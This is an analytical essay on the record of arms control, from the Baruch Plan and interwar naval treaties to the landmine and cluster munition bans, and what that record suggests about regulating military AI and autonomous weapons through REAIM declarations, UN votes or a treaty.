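Rival powers have agreed to limit battleships, nuclear tests, missiles and poison gas, often while preparing for war against each other. These agreements usually left an important area unrestricted, and governments then competed harder there. The first and most ambitious attempt to control nuclear weapons produced no agreement.

### The Baruch Plan

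In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up on certain conditions. Its negotiator, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the UN Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority own or control every dangerous atomic activity and inspect the rest. Once the authority was running, the United States would stop making bombs and destroy the ones it had. Violators would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

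The idea of international ownership came from a board of consultants that included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. According to a 1972 study for the U.S. Congress, the consultants thought inspection alone would fail. Peaceful and military atomic work use many of the same processes, so inspectors would have to guess what a plant's owner intended. If only the authority could mine uranium or run a plutonium reactor, any national mine or reactor would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

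Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with the steps in the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and then work out how to check compliance. He also refused to give up the veto.

Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories to foreigners, who would have seen how badly the war had weakened the country, while the United States still had its bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Rivals can sometimes solve this problem by dividing an exchange into small steps, so that neither risks much at once. The Americans did propose stages, but a few hidden bombs would have mattered enormously, and American scientists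 would still have known how to make them.

In December 1946 the commission voted ten to none to approve a report based largely on the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. According to a Department of Energy history, the plan was a dead letter by early 1947. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

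A better-designed plan than Baruch's would probably have failed too. Stalin softened his position on inspection in November 1946, when he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council's system, where he had a veto. But he had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's later judgement that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew Truman would not give up his.

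American officials also disagreed about how long their monopoly would last. Two scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, expected the Soviet Union to need three or four years to build a bomb, while General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought 20 years more likely. The Soviet Union took four years. A government has little reason to hurry towards a compromise if it expects a 20-year lead.

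### Battleships, and the ships left out

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were building battleships that none of them could comfortably afford. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. The treaty allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each (UK Foreign Office, 1924), a ratio of 5:5:3 among the three largest navies. It also limited new ships of these types to 35,000 tons each, and the parties agreed to build hardly any for ten years.

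A fixed ratio eases the fear of relative gains, because everyone can save money without falling behind. It also made Japan's inferiority permanent. Japanese naval planners objected to a limit of 60% of American tonnage because they believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be at least 50% stronger than the defender. The American fleet would be 67% stronger (10/6) under that limit, but only 43% stronger (10/7) if Japan were allowed 70%.

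Japan accepted 60% partly because Britain and the United States promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. American codebreakers had also read Tokyo's instructions, so the American delegates knew Japan would settle for 60% if pressed.

The treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. Britain had wanted to abolish submarines, but France refused, so Britain would not limit the smaller ships it needed to hunt them. Navies soon built cruisers to the maximum permitted size, a type that the U.S. Naval Institute (1931) credited the conference with creating. In 1925, a newspaper in New Zealand's Papers Past archive counted 40 modern British cruisers against nine American ones and predicted a new race in cruisers.

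The treaty also encouraged navies to build aircraft carriers. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) explains that most navies had used up their battleship allowance but hardly touched their carrier allowance, and that each could convert two hulls it would otherwise have scrapped. Japan's *Akagi* and *Kaga* were conversions of this kind, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The negotiators had put their tightest limits on battleships, which admirals valued most in 1922 but which were no longer the most important ships by 1941.

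A 1927 conference failed to limit the smaller ships. The United States wanted a few heavily armed cruisers to accompany its battle fleet, while Britain wanted many lighter ones to police its empire. According to EBSCO's account of the 1930 London treaty, negotiators resolved this disagreement by dividing cruisers into two classes and limiting each separately.

Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, announced in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaties, and walked out of the next conference in January 1936. Americans took this calmly, according to a later article from the U.S. Naval Institute. The Los Angeles Times welcomed a naval race, which American and British leaders were confident of winning. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and in 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the maximum size the treaties had allowed.

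Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, class the interwar naval limits as short-lived and New START as a success, but the naval limits lasted almost 15 years from signature, about as long as New START. Closer monitoring would not have saved them, because Japan left openly. It wanted an empire, and the fleet ratio was meant to keep it from defending one.

### The test ban, SALT I and START

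By the early 1960s, scientists were finding fallout from nuclear tests in milk and children's teeth. The United States and the Soviet Union could detect each other's atmospheric tests from far away by sampling the air. Underground tests were harder to identify because seismographs could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. In early 1963 they asked for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three.

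In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but still allowed them underground. The two superpowers then conducted more than 1,000 underground tests, about twice as many as all their tests before the ban. American military chiefs had made a vigorous underground testing programme a condition of their support for the ban.

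The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout, even though France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. It did much less to slow the development of new warheads. Better seismology later made a full ban easier to check, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes an international network of 300 sensor stations for detecting tests. The main nuclear powers signed a ban on all tests in 1996, but it has never entered into force.

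SALT I, the 1972 agreement on long-range missiles, also limited only what was easy to monitor. Satellites could count silos and missile submarines, so the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of launchers, at 1,054 and 1,618 respectively on land. Satellites could not see how many warheads each missile carried.

In June 1970, seven months after the talks started, the United States began deploying missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. It offered to ban them if the Soviet Union accepted inspectors, which was unlikely. The Soviet Union proposed banning their production but not the tests it needed to catch up. Neither side found the other's offer attractive, and the agreement did not cover these weapons.

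The United States had roughly 5,700 long-range warheads in 1972 and the Soviet Union about 2,500. By 1990, each had more than 10,000.

Multiple warheads also made a surprise attack more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use up all 1,000 missiles to destroy 500 silos, and the other side would still have 500 missiles. With ten warheads per missile, the attacker could destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800. The other side could still retaliate with submarines and bombers, but a cap on launchers did not remove the advantage of striking first at silos.

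Both governments broadly kept to SALT I, and Scharre and Lamberth count it as a success. It looks weaker by Downs and his colleagues' standard of depth, because the arsenals grew so much under it. Its companion, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, went deeper. It restricted missile defences, which removed one reason for each side to build still more missiles. The restrictions lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

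START, which the two countries signed in 1991, limited warheads as well, to 6,000 on each side under its counting rules. This required inspectors. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, list three kinds of inspection:

- routine visits to declared sites;
- visits at short notice to places where one side suspected a violation;
- a permanent presence at certain facilities, where inspectors checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold a banned item.

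Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union used inspections for intermediate-range missiles, under the INF Treaty, before they accepted them for long-range missiles under START, where the stakes were higher. Politics had also changed, as Mikhail Gorbachev was opening up a country that could no longer afford the arms race. START's inspections might have been as unacceptable in 1972 as those in the Baruch Plan were in 1946.

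Baker finds that the strongest inspection systems for nuclear weapons have had no known major failure and caught the few known serious violations, though any undiscovered violations would be missing from that record. Weaker systems have failed. Before 1991, for example, inspectors in Iraq looked mainly at the sites Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme.

### Bans on particular weapons

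In 1899 governments meeting in The Hague agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons for five years. Nobody yet knew what air attack could do, so they gave up little by agreeing. A second conference renewed the ban in 1907, but without Germany and France. A German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège in August 1914, and by the Second World War air forces were destroying whole cities.

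The 1899 conference also banned projectiles whose purpose was to spread poisonous gas. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine and let the wind carry it towards the French lines. Germany argued that this was legal because it had fired no projectiles, although it had already fired gas shells twice, without much effect. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a false newspaper report of a French gas shell may have encouraged the German programme, because Germany feared losing a race for a weapon that might end the war.

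Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1% of the dead, and did not decide the outcome. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons, but not their possession. Many governments reserved the right to use gas if an enemy used it first, so the protocol relied partly on the mutual threat of retaliation.

The main powers entered the Second World War with large stocks of poison gas and hardly used them in battle against enemies who could reply in kind. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, where neither had to fear retaliation in kind. This suggests that fear of retaliation mattered more than the law. The law still helped, because "no gas" was a limit that every army understood. That limit has held less well in smaller wars. Iraq used gas extensively against Iran in the 1980s, and Syria's government later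 used it against its own people.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further and banned development, production and stockpiling, but it did not provide for inspectors. The United States gave up almost nothing by joining, because it had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969 after deciding that they added little to its nuclear arsenal.

The Soviet Union helped launch the Biological Weapons Convention while starting a much larger secret weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after scientists began defecting in 1989, and parts of it continued into the 1990s. Soviet officials reportedly assumed the Americans were cheating too.

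Scharre and Lamberth describe the ban on biological weapons as one of the most successful ever. That seems generous, given that one of the two strongest military powers broke it for about 20 years. The description is fairer if success is judged by whether the weapons were used, since no country has fought a major biological war.

States have followed the 1995 ban on blinding lasers more closely. Armies could have built such weapons, and a Chinese company was already advertising one, but none has come into wide use. The protocol covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle an enemy temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth point out that it isn't obvious why blinding a soldier is worse than killing one. The ban probably lasted because temporary dazzling serves much of the same military purpose.

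### Hotlines and rules at sea

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to transmit, translate and decode. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, which became known as the hotline. The agreement did not require either side to use the link or to be truthful when using it.

The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and American aircraft took off to investigate. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders why the planes were in the air, so that they would not mistake the flights for an attack on Egypt. The two countries later moved the link to satellites and kept it for the rest of the Cold War.

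American and Soviet warships harassed each other by cutting across each other's paths and aiming their guns. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two governments agreed that their captains would keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks. The agreement set no minimum distance between ships, did not limit where navies could sail and barely affected submerged submarines.

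American naval officers reported fewer serious incidents with the Soviet navy after the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. Neither navy published a consistent count, so nobody can say reliably how large the fall was or how much of it the agreement caused. The navies kept meeting every year to go over complaints, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when the Senate would no longer vote on SALT II. It probably helped that naval officers ran these meetings with little publicity.

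The agreement could not settle disputes about the naval operations themselves. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, because the United States claimed a right to sail through Soviet coastal waters and the Soviet Union denied it.

### What separated success from failure?

Scharre and Lamberth argue that the success of arms control depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. States want a limit more when a weapon seems horrible and less when it is useful in war. A limit works better if it is clear, armies can realistically obey it, rivals can see whether others are obeying, and few states have to agree. Scharre and Lamberth build on earlier studies by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who use longer lists of factors but both treat a weapon's military effectiveness as arguably the most important.

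The table gives rough ratings of the episodes above on five of these factors. Military value here means the value of what states had to give up, which may be much less than the value of the weapon itself.

| Agreement | Military value given up | Perceived horror | Clear line? | Could rivals check? | States needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Very high | Very high | Yes | Only with deep access | Mainly 2 | No agreement |
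| Naval limits, 1922 | High | Low | Yes | Yes | 5 | Lapsed in 1936 |
| Test ban, 1963 | Fairly low | High, from fallout | Yes | Yes | Mainly 2 | Still in force |
| SALT I | Moderate | Very high | Yes | Yes | 2 | Kept, but warheads multiplied |
| START | Moderate | Very high | Complicated | Yes, with inspectors | 2 | Kept until it expired in 2009 |
| Balloon ban, 1899 | Low, then high | Low | Yes | Yes | Several | Abandoned by 1914 |
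| Gas protocol, 1925 | Fairly low | High | Yes | Yes, for use | Many | Mostly kept between major powers |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low for the US | High | Mostly | No | Several | Broken in secret |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | High | Yes | Partly | Several | Kept |
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Low | None | Fairly | Yes | 2 | Mostly kept |

Military value is the factor that best fits these outcomes. Governments generally kept promises that required them to give up little of military value, and refused or abandoned those that required them to give up a lot. START is the main exception, but even under START each country kept thousands of warheads, more than enough to destroy the other. Several agreements on very powerful weapons succeeded because they let countries keep most of that power.

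The horror of a weapon explains less about whether states will limit it. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than any other weapon in the table, yet states have kept them, while the naval limits had nothing to do with horror. A clear rule was not enough either, since the balloon ban was very clear and still failed. The Baruch Plan failed even though it mainly needed two governments to agree. Verification was essential for START's warhead limits, but inspectors cannot keep a government in an agreement it no longer wants. Everyone saw Japan's departure from the naval treaties coming, and verification would not have prevented it.

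Whether armies can realistically obey a rule in wartime matters a great deal for military AI. In the 1930s, naval powers agreed that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first getting the crews to safety. To do this, a submarine had to surface, where an armed merchant ship could ram or shell it. The merchant ship could also radio for help. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Germany ordered its submarines to follow the rules, but it began relaxing them within weeks. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor.

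A rule that a person must approve each strike could come under similar pressure. It would be easy to follow in peacetime, but once jamming cut the radio link, a commander might have to choose between breaking the rule and losing the drone.

Scharre and Lamberth conclude that complete bans generally last better than rules that allow a weapon only in some circumstances, and the submarine rules are one of their main examples. If they are right, the two-tier approach to autonomous weapons might sustain a ban on a narrow class of weapons, but its rules for using the rest would erode in a serious war. Wartime rules still have some value if armies follow them most of the time, as the wider law of war shows. A government might also accept a complete ban only if it covers little that its army wants, which may partly explain why such bans last.

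They also find that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on whether it works. States broke binding treaties in both world wars and have kept informal understandings, such as US and Soviet restraint on anti-satellite weapons in the 1980s. This gives some support to the case for modest, non-binding steps. But governments may choose informal agreements when the matter is easy, in which case the comparison is weak evidence of how the same promise would have fared as a treaty.

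All these conclusions rest on few cases. Five factors that can each be high or low make 32 combinations, and ten episodes are too few to separate their effects. Scharre and Lamberth's table has 44 entries, from poisoned arrows to cluster munitions, but later agreements often copied earlier ones, so the entries are not independent.

The choice of cases also makes arms control look more successful than it was. The table mostly covers rules that states or rulers adopted, so it leaves out most talks that collapsed and all the weapons that nobody tried to limit. Only six of its 44 entries appear as outright failures, and the Baruch Plan is not included. Scharre and Lamberth themselves say that arms control is the exception.

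Hindsight is also a problem. Historians rate the military value of gas as low partly because armies did not use it in the Second World War, and then cite its low value to explain why armies did not use it. Yet German generals in 1915 thought gas might win the war. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to rate each weapon by how useful governments believed it was when they signed, and then check whether those ratings predicted how the governments behaved.

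### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the engine than to a particular weapon. Scharre and Lamberth compare a promise of "no AI" to a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. They still think the industrial period is the best comparison, because governments tried to control particular products of industry, including submarines, aircraft and gas. The leading powers met to discuss arms control in 17 years between 1874 and 1938, but much of what they agreed on did not last through the next war.

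Numerical limits transfer especially badly to military AI. Battleship tonnage was a tolerable measure of naval power, so five navies could bargain over a ratio. Targeting software has no equivalent measure. Two armies with the same number of drones may have very different capabilities, and either could change its own overnight. Governments could cap the number of drones, much as SALT I capped launchers, but the drones' software could still improve, as the number of warheads grew under SALT I.

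AI also changes faster than negotiators work. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate, and in that time the United States deployed the weapons that undermined it. The CCW's new mandate runs for two years and may produce only a draft. Fujimoto and Benz add that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead AI development. A government that signed a treaty in 1972 promised to restrain its own programme, but a limit on AI might also have to bind firms that have commercial reasons to continue.

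Restraint over gas depended on everyone being able to see a violation and retaliate in kind. With autonomous weapons, the victim often cannot tell whether there was a violation. The rules for avoiding incidents at sea depended instead on the danger that a collision could kill sailors on both ships. A navy that sends out an uncrewed boat risks only the boat, so its commanders have less reason to be careful, although they would still want to avoid starting a war.

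Politics today are also less favourable to arms control than in the late Cold War. Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, call traditional nuclear arms control dead. They point out that the main nuclear rivalry now has three sides, and that partisanship in Congress makes it hard for an American president to conclude a treaty and keep it. They instead propose informal rules about dangerous behaviour, which would not require China to accept limits on its arsenal. They admit that someone must decide which behaviour is "responsible", and that informal arrangements tend to favour the powerful. Russia has made much the same complaint about military AI.

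The Cold War record may make military AI look harder to control than it is. Washington and Moscow were negotiating over weapons that each believed its survival depended on, and most military uses of AI are less important than that. The ban on blinding lasers may be a better guide to some of these uses, particularly those that armies do not yet rely on.

From the start, most of the agreements described here had the consent of the states that owned the weapons. But supporters of the later treaties on landmines and cluster munitions went ahead without several of the largest owners of those weapons, including the United States, Russia and China.

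## Can rules work without the major powers?

States that want rules for military AI can act without the United States, Russia and China. They can invite others to endorse a declaration, pass a resolution in the UN General Assembly, or negotiate a treaty among themselves. So far they have produced declarations and resolutions, and the United States has stopped supporting both. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions are the best evidence of what a binding agreement without the major powers could achieve.

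### The REAIM declarations

No government can block a text at the REAIM summits, because each one decides for itself whether to endorse it.

| Summit | Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No | No |

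The totals for the first two summits come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research institute in Singapore. In A Coruña, 85 states attended and 35 endorsed the text, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. RSIS counted 40 endorsements three weeks later, and the official list in *A Coruña Declaration*, from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has since reached 45, which is still fewer than in 2023.

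REAIM (2026) invites governments, companies and others to put the principles of the earlier declarations into practice. Some of its suggestions would take an army real work, such as limiting each AI system to the uses it has been tested for, keeping audit trails, reporting incidents, and training operators before they use a system in the field. It also recommends that software advising commanders support their judgement without replacing it. Governments could exchange methods for reviewing new weapons, hold joint exercises, visit each other's facilities and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. All of this is voluntary, and some of it applies only "where consistent with national security".

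The text also mentions reliability, traceability and explainability, three terms that American and Russian diplomats had removed from the Geneva report seven months later. A group without the major powers can evidently keep language that gets removed in a forum that requires consensus. The gain is small, though, because endorsing states mostly "recognise the challenges" in these areas.

Even without Washington and Beijing, some reluctant governments remained. An expert commission attached to the summits made five core recommendations, but RSIS finds only two of them in the text. The other three were a binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS considers the omissions unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals and new bodies cost money. Britain, France and Pakistan, which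 all have nuclear weapons, endorsed the text without the nuclear recommendation.

### Why support fell in 2026

Delegates told Reuters (via ThePrint) that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. President Trump had been threatening to annex Greenland in the weeks before the summit. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments hesitated because they were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. RSIS adds that the organisers had planned the summit for 2025 and lost momentum when it was delayed. It rejects the idea that the General Assembly's work on military AI drew states away, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsor that work too.

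The list of endorsers partly supports both of the delegates' reasons. Most of Washington's large European allies signed, including Britain, France, Germany and Italy, so the quarrel did not deter Europe as a whole. But five EU members did not sign: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. The first four border Russia and depend heavily on American protection. They had reason to avoid both annoying Washington and making promises about weapons they might soon need, but the list cannot show which reason mattered more.

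Endorsements seem to be a poor measure of how far states support limits on military AI, though RSIS treats them as a barometer. The list of endorsers omits Brazil and Mexico, which want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but includes Türkiye, which opposes one.

### Votes in the General Assembly

Resolutions on weapons go through the Assembly's First Committee, where every member state has a vote, before the Assembly's final vote later in the year. The figures below show votes for, votes against and abstentions.

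| Year | Subject | First Committee | Final vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2024 | Military AI in general | 165–2–6 | 159–2–5 |
| 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2025 | Military AI in general | 166–5–5 or 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 |
| 2026 | Autonomous weapons | 163 for, 5 against | – |

Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports 166 votes in favour in the 2025 committee vote on military AI, while Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reports 163. The difference doesn't matter much. Totals change by ten or more between the committee and the final vote, partly because delegations are absent, and the final vote in 2023 came three days before Christmas. The 2026 figure is from the committee, so the fair comparison is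 with 156 the year before.

The votes of individual countries are more informative than the totals. On autonomous weapons, Russia has voted against every year. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 and against in 2025 and 2026. India moved in the opposite direction, voting against in 2023, abstaining in 2024 and voting in favour in 2025. China abstained from 2023 to 2025.

India still did not support a treaty. Klare reported in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* that the 2024 resolution set up consultations in New York, and India dislikes parallel talks outside the CCW. The 2025 resolution encouraged the CCW's members to finish the experts' work there, "with a view to future negotiations". India could support that and still oppose negotiating soon.

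Several states near Russia also abstained in 2024, including Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. Of these, only Poland still abstained in the final vote of 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

The United States supported the first resolution on military AI in general in 2024 but opposed the second a year later, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. China and India neither opposed the second resolution nor abstained in the final vote. Explaining its vote, the United States said it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It also stayed away from the informal talks held under the resolution in Geneva in June 2026 (Klare, 2026).

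About 160 states have supported the resolutions on autonomous weapons. American opposition has hardly reduced these majorities, which suggests that other governments do not follow the United States on this question. But a vote for more discussion commits a government to little. Fewer states have called for a new treaty, though Human Rights Watch (2024) counted more than 100, and some of those might not join one that the major powers had rejected.

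In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. By October 2025, 95 states had signed it and 74 had joined, according to the United Nations, but no state with nuclear weapons had done either.

### How states left consensus talks on mines and cluster munitions

The landmine treaty began with a disappointing result in the CCW. In May 1996 its members tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or touches a tripwire. Armies could keep using these mines as long as they were detectable and either destroyed themselves or lay in marked and guarded fields. In October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting every government to come back within 14 months and sign a complete ban.

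Governments that wanted a ban on anti-personnel mines wrote the text, and in Oslo in September 1997 they adopted rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, permission to keep certain mines packed together with anti-tank mines, a delay, and a right to withdraw in wartime. The others refused, and 122 states signed the treaty that December without the United States.

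Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and some don't explode until a farmer or a child disturbs them. Members of the CCW refused to open negotiations on a ban in November 2006, a few months after Israel had used the weapons heavily in Lebanon. Norway then invited interested governments to Oslo, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. To keep the support of America's allies, the negotiators allowed the forces of treaty members to fight alongside countries that still used cluster munitions.

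The United States responded by seeking a weaker protocol in the CCW, and China, India and Russia were prepared to accept it. The protocol would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed newer ones with certain safeguards, after a transition of up to 12 years. American officials said the ban would cover more than two million of their own weapons.

In November 2011 about 50 states, most of them members of the new treaty, rejected the protocol because they thought it would give legal cover to weapons they had just outlawed. This time the states with the most ambitious aims used the consensus rule to block an agreement. They may have been right to protect their treaty, but the largest owners of cluster munitions then remained free of any specific rule on them. Nobody can know whether Russia would have obeyed such a rule in Ukraine.

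The same conflict could arise over autonomous weapons. The CCW is due to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. If a group of states concluded a strong treaty elsewhere in the meantime, those states might reject a weak CCW text that could have bound Russia and the United States to at least some rules.

A less drastic way around a veto is to negotiate by consensus and vote only at the end. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. The major powers had helped write the text, which made it easier for them to join later, as China did in 2020. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

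### What the treaties changed

Members of both treaties have done most of what they promised. They have destroyed more than 55 million anti-personnel mines. By the end of 2023, they had also destroyed all the cluster munitions they had declared, nearly 1.5 million weapons containing almost 180 million small bombs. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, but the Landmine Monitor, an annual survey by supporters of the ban, now lists only about a dozen as producers. About half of the countries that made cluster munitions have stopped.

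These treaties also seem to have affected states that never joined. Open trade in anti-personnel mines almost ended, and India and Pakistan, which still produce them, declared that they would not export any. The United States hardly used any for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower argues that the landmine treaty changed what even states outside it regarded as acceptable.

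It is hard to separate the treaty's influence from that of the campaign behind it. The United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. Armies also had less use for minefields after the Cold War. American policy has since changed repeatedly. Obama barred the use of anti-personnel mines outside Korea in 2014, Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, Biden restored it in 2022, and Hegseth reportedly ordered its removal in December 2025.

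The market for cluster munitions offers a clearer example. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced that it would stop making them. It had relied on foreign sales, which the political climate had made difficult to get approved. The United States was not a party to the treaty, and at the time still considered the weapons useful.

The war in Ukraine has reversed some of this. Russia has laid mines extensively and has used cluster munitions since the first days of the invasion. Ukraine has used cluster munitions too. The United States began sending them to Ukraine in July 2023, and some reportedly passed through an American base in Germany, which belongs to the treaty banning cluster munitions. In November 2024, Biden approved a transfer of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, although Ukraine belongs to the treaty that bans them.

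States outside the landmine treaty still hold roughly 45 to 50 million anti-personnel mines, and Russia has more than half of them. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, but had risen above 6,000 by 2024. Clearance work probably accounts for much of the fall and wars for much of the rise, so these figures measure the treaty's effect only roughly.

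### The members that left

In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty. It had never owned any cluster munitions, but it wanted the option of using them against a Russian invasion. Five states that border Russia then left the landmine treaty: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026.

Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the landmine treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a member at war when its withdrawal notice period ends has to stay until the war is over. That rule was meant to keep states from leaving when they most wanted landmines. Finland and its neighbours avoided the restriction by leaving while at peace.

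The five countries that left the landmine treaty were among the members most likely to need mines in a war against a non-member. They made up only 3% of the treaty's 166 members, and Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay. In December 2025, according to the United Nations, 159 states supported the annual resolution on the treaty and only Russia voted against. But a member that expects no invasion gives up little by staying, so its continued membership is weaker evidence that the treaty restrains anyone.

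The treaty did affect the departing states. Finland joined in 2012 and spent the next few years destroying about a million mines, which it now has to replace. The treaty kept mines out of the Finnish army for over a decade, though Finns who worry about Russia might count that against it.

### The case for a treaty on autonomous weapons

Guterres called for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a video message to the November conference (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The conference left the legal form open, and supporters of a treaty must now decide whether to stay in the CCW for two more years or leave.

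Willing states could agree on a treaty much faster without the major powers. The landmine ban took 14 months from Axworthy's invitation to the signing ceremony, whereas governments have discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW since 2014. The treaty could also be stricter, since it would not need Russian or American consent. Members could write its definitions into their criminal law, procurement rules and military manuals. Their officers would then know what they may do, including when an ally offers them a weapon or asks them to join an operation.

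Stigma might eventually affect non-members too. Governments that use a weapon most others have outlawed have to explain themselves, and their allies may refuse to host or transport it. Allies can easily make exceptions in a war they support, as when American cluster shells passed through Germany. But Biden's government still felt obliged to justify those shipments in public, which it seldom had to do for ordinary artillery shells.

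A treaty could also make the weapons more expensive. Suppose a company spends $600 million developing an autonomous drone that costs $20,000 to build. If it sells 10,000 to its own army and 20,000 abroad, development adds $20,000 to the cost of each drone, for a total of $40,000. If all the foreign buyers joined a treaty and stopped buying, development would add $60,000, and each drone would cost $80,000.

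The effect shrinks if civilian sales have already paid for most of the software. With only $100 million left to recover, losing the foreign buyers would raise the cost from about $23,000 to $30,000. Much of what makes a drone autonomous, such as cameras, chips and software that recognises objects, comes from civilian industry. A treaty would therefore put less pressure on cheap drones than on expensive weapons that only an army would buy.

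### The case against

Such a treaty would not bind the armies that use these weapons most. Deen mentions the use of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in wars in Ukraine, the Palestinian territories, Lebanon and Iran. Russia, Israel and the United States are very unlikely to join a strict ban, and Ukraine could hardly accept one while Russia stayed out, so civilians in those wars might not benefit for years.

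Members might also leave if they felt threatened, as five of Russia's neighbours did with the landmine treaty. Other countries had some warning, because the treaty requires six months' notice and an army that has destroyed its mines needs time to obtain new ones. But a country with remotely piloted drones might need only new software to make them autonomous. It could prepare that software in secret while still a member, and its opponents would have no growing stockpile to notice.

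The same problem affects compliance in peacetime. Members of the landmine treaty report how many mines they have destroyed, and observers can watch the explosions. Observers have no similar way to check that a government has deleted every copy of its targeting software.

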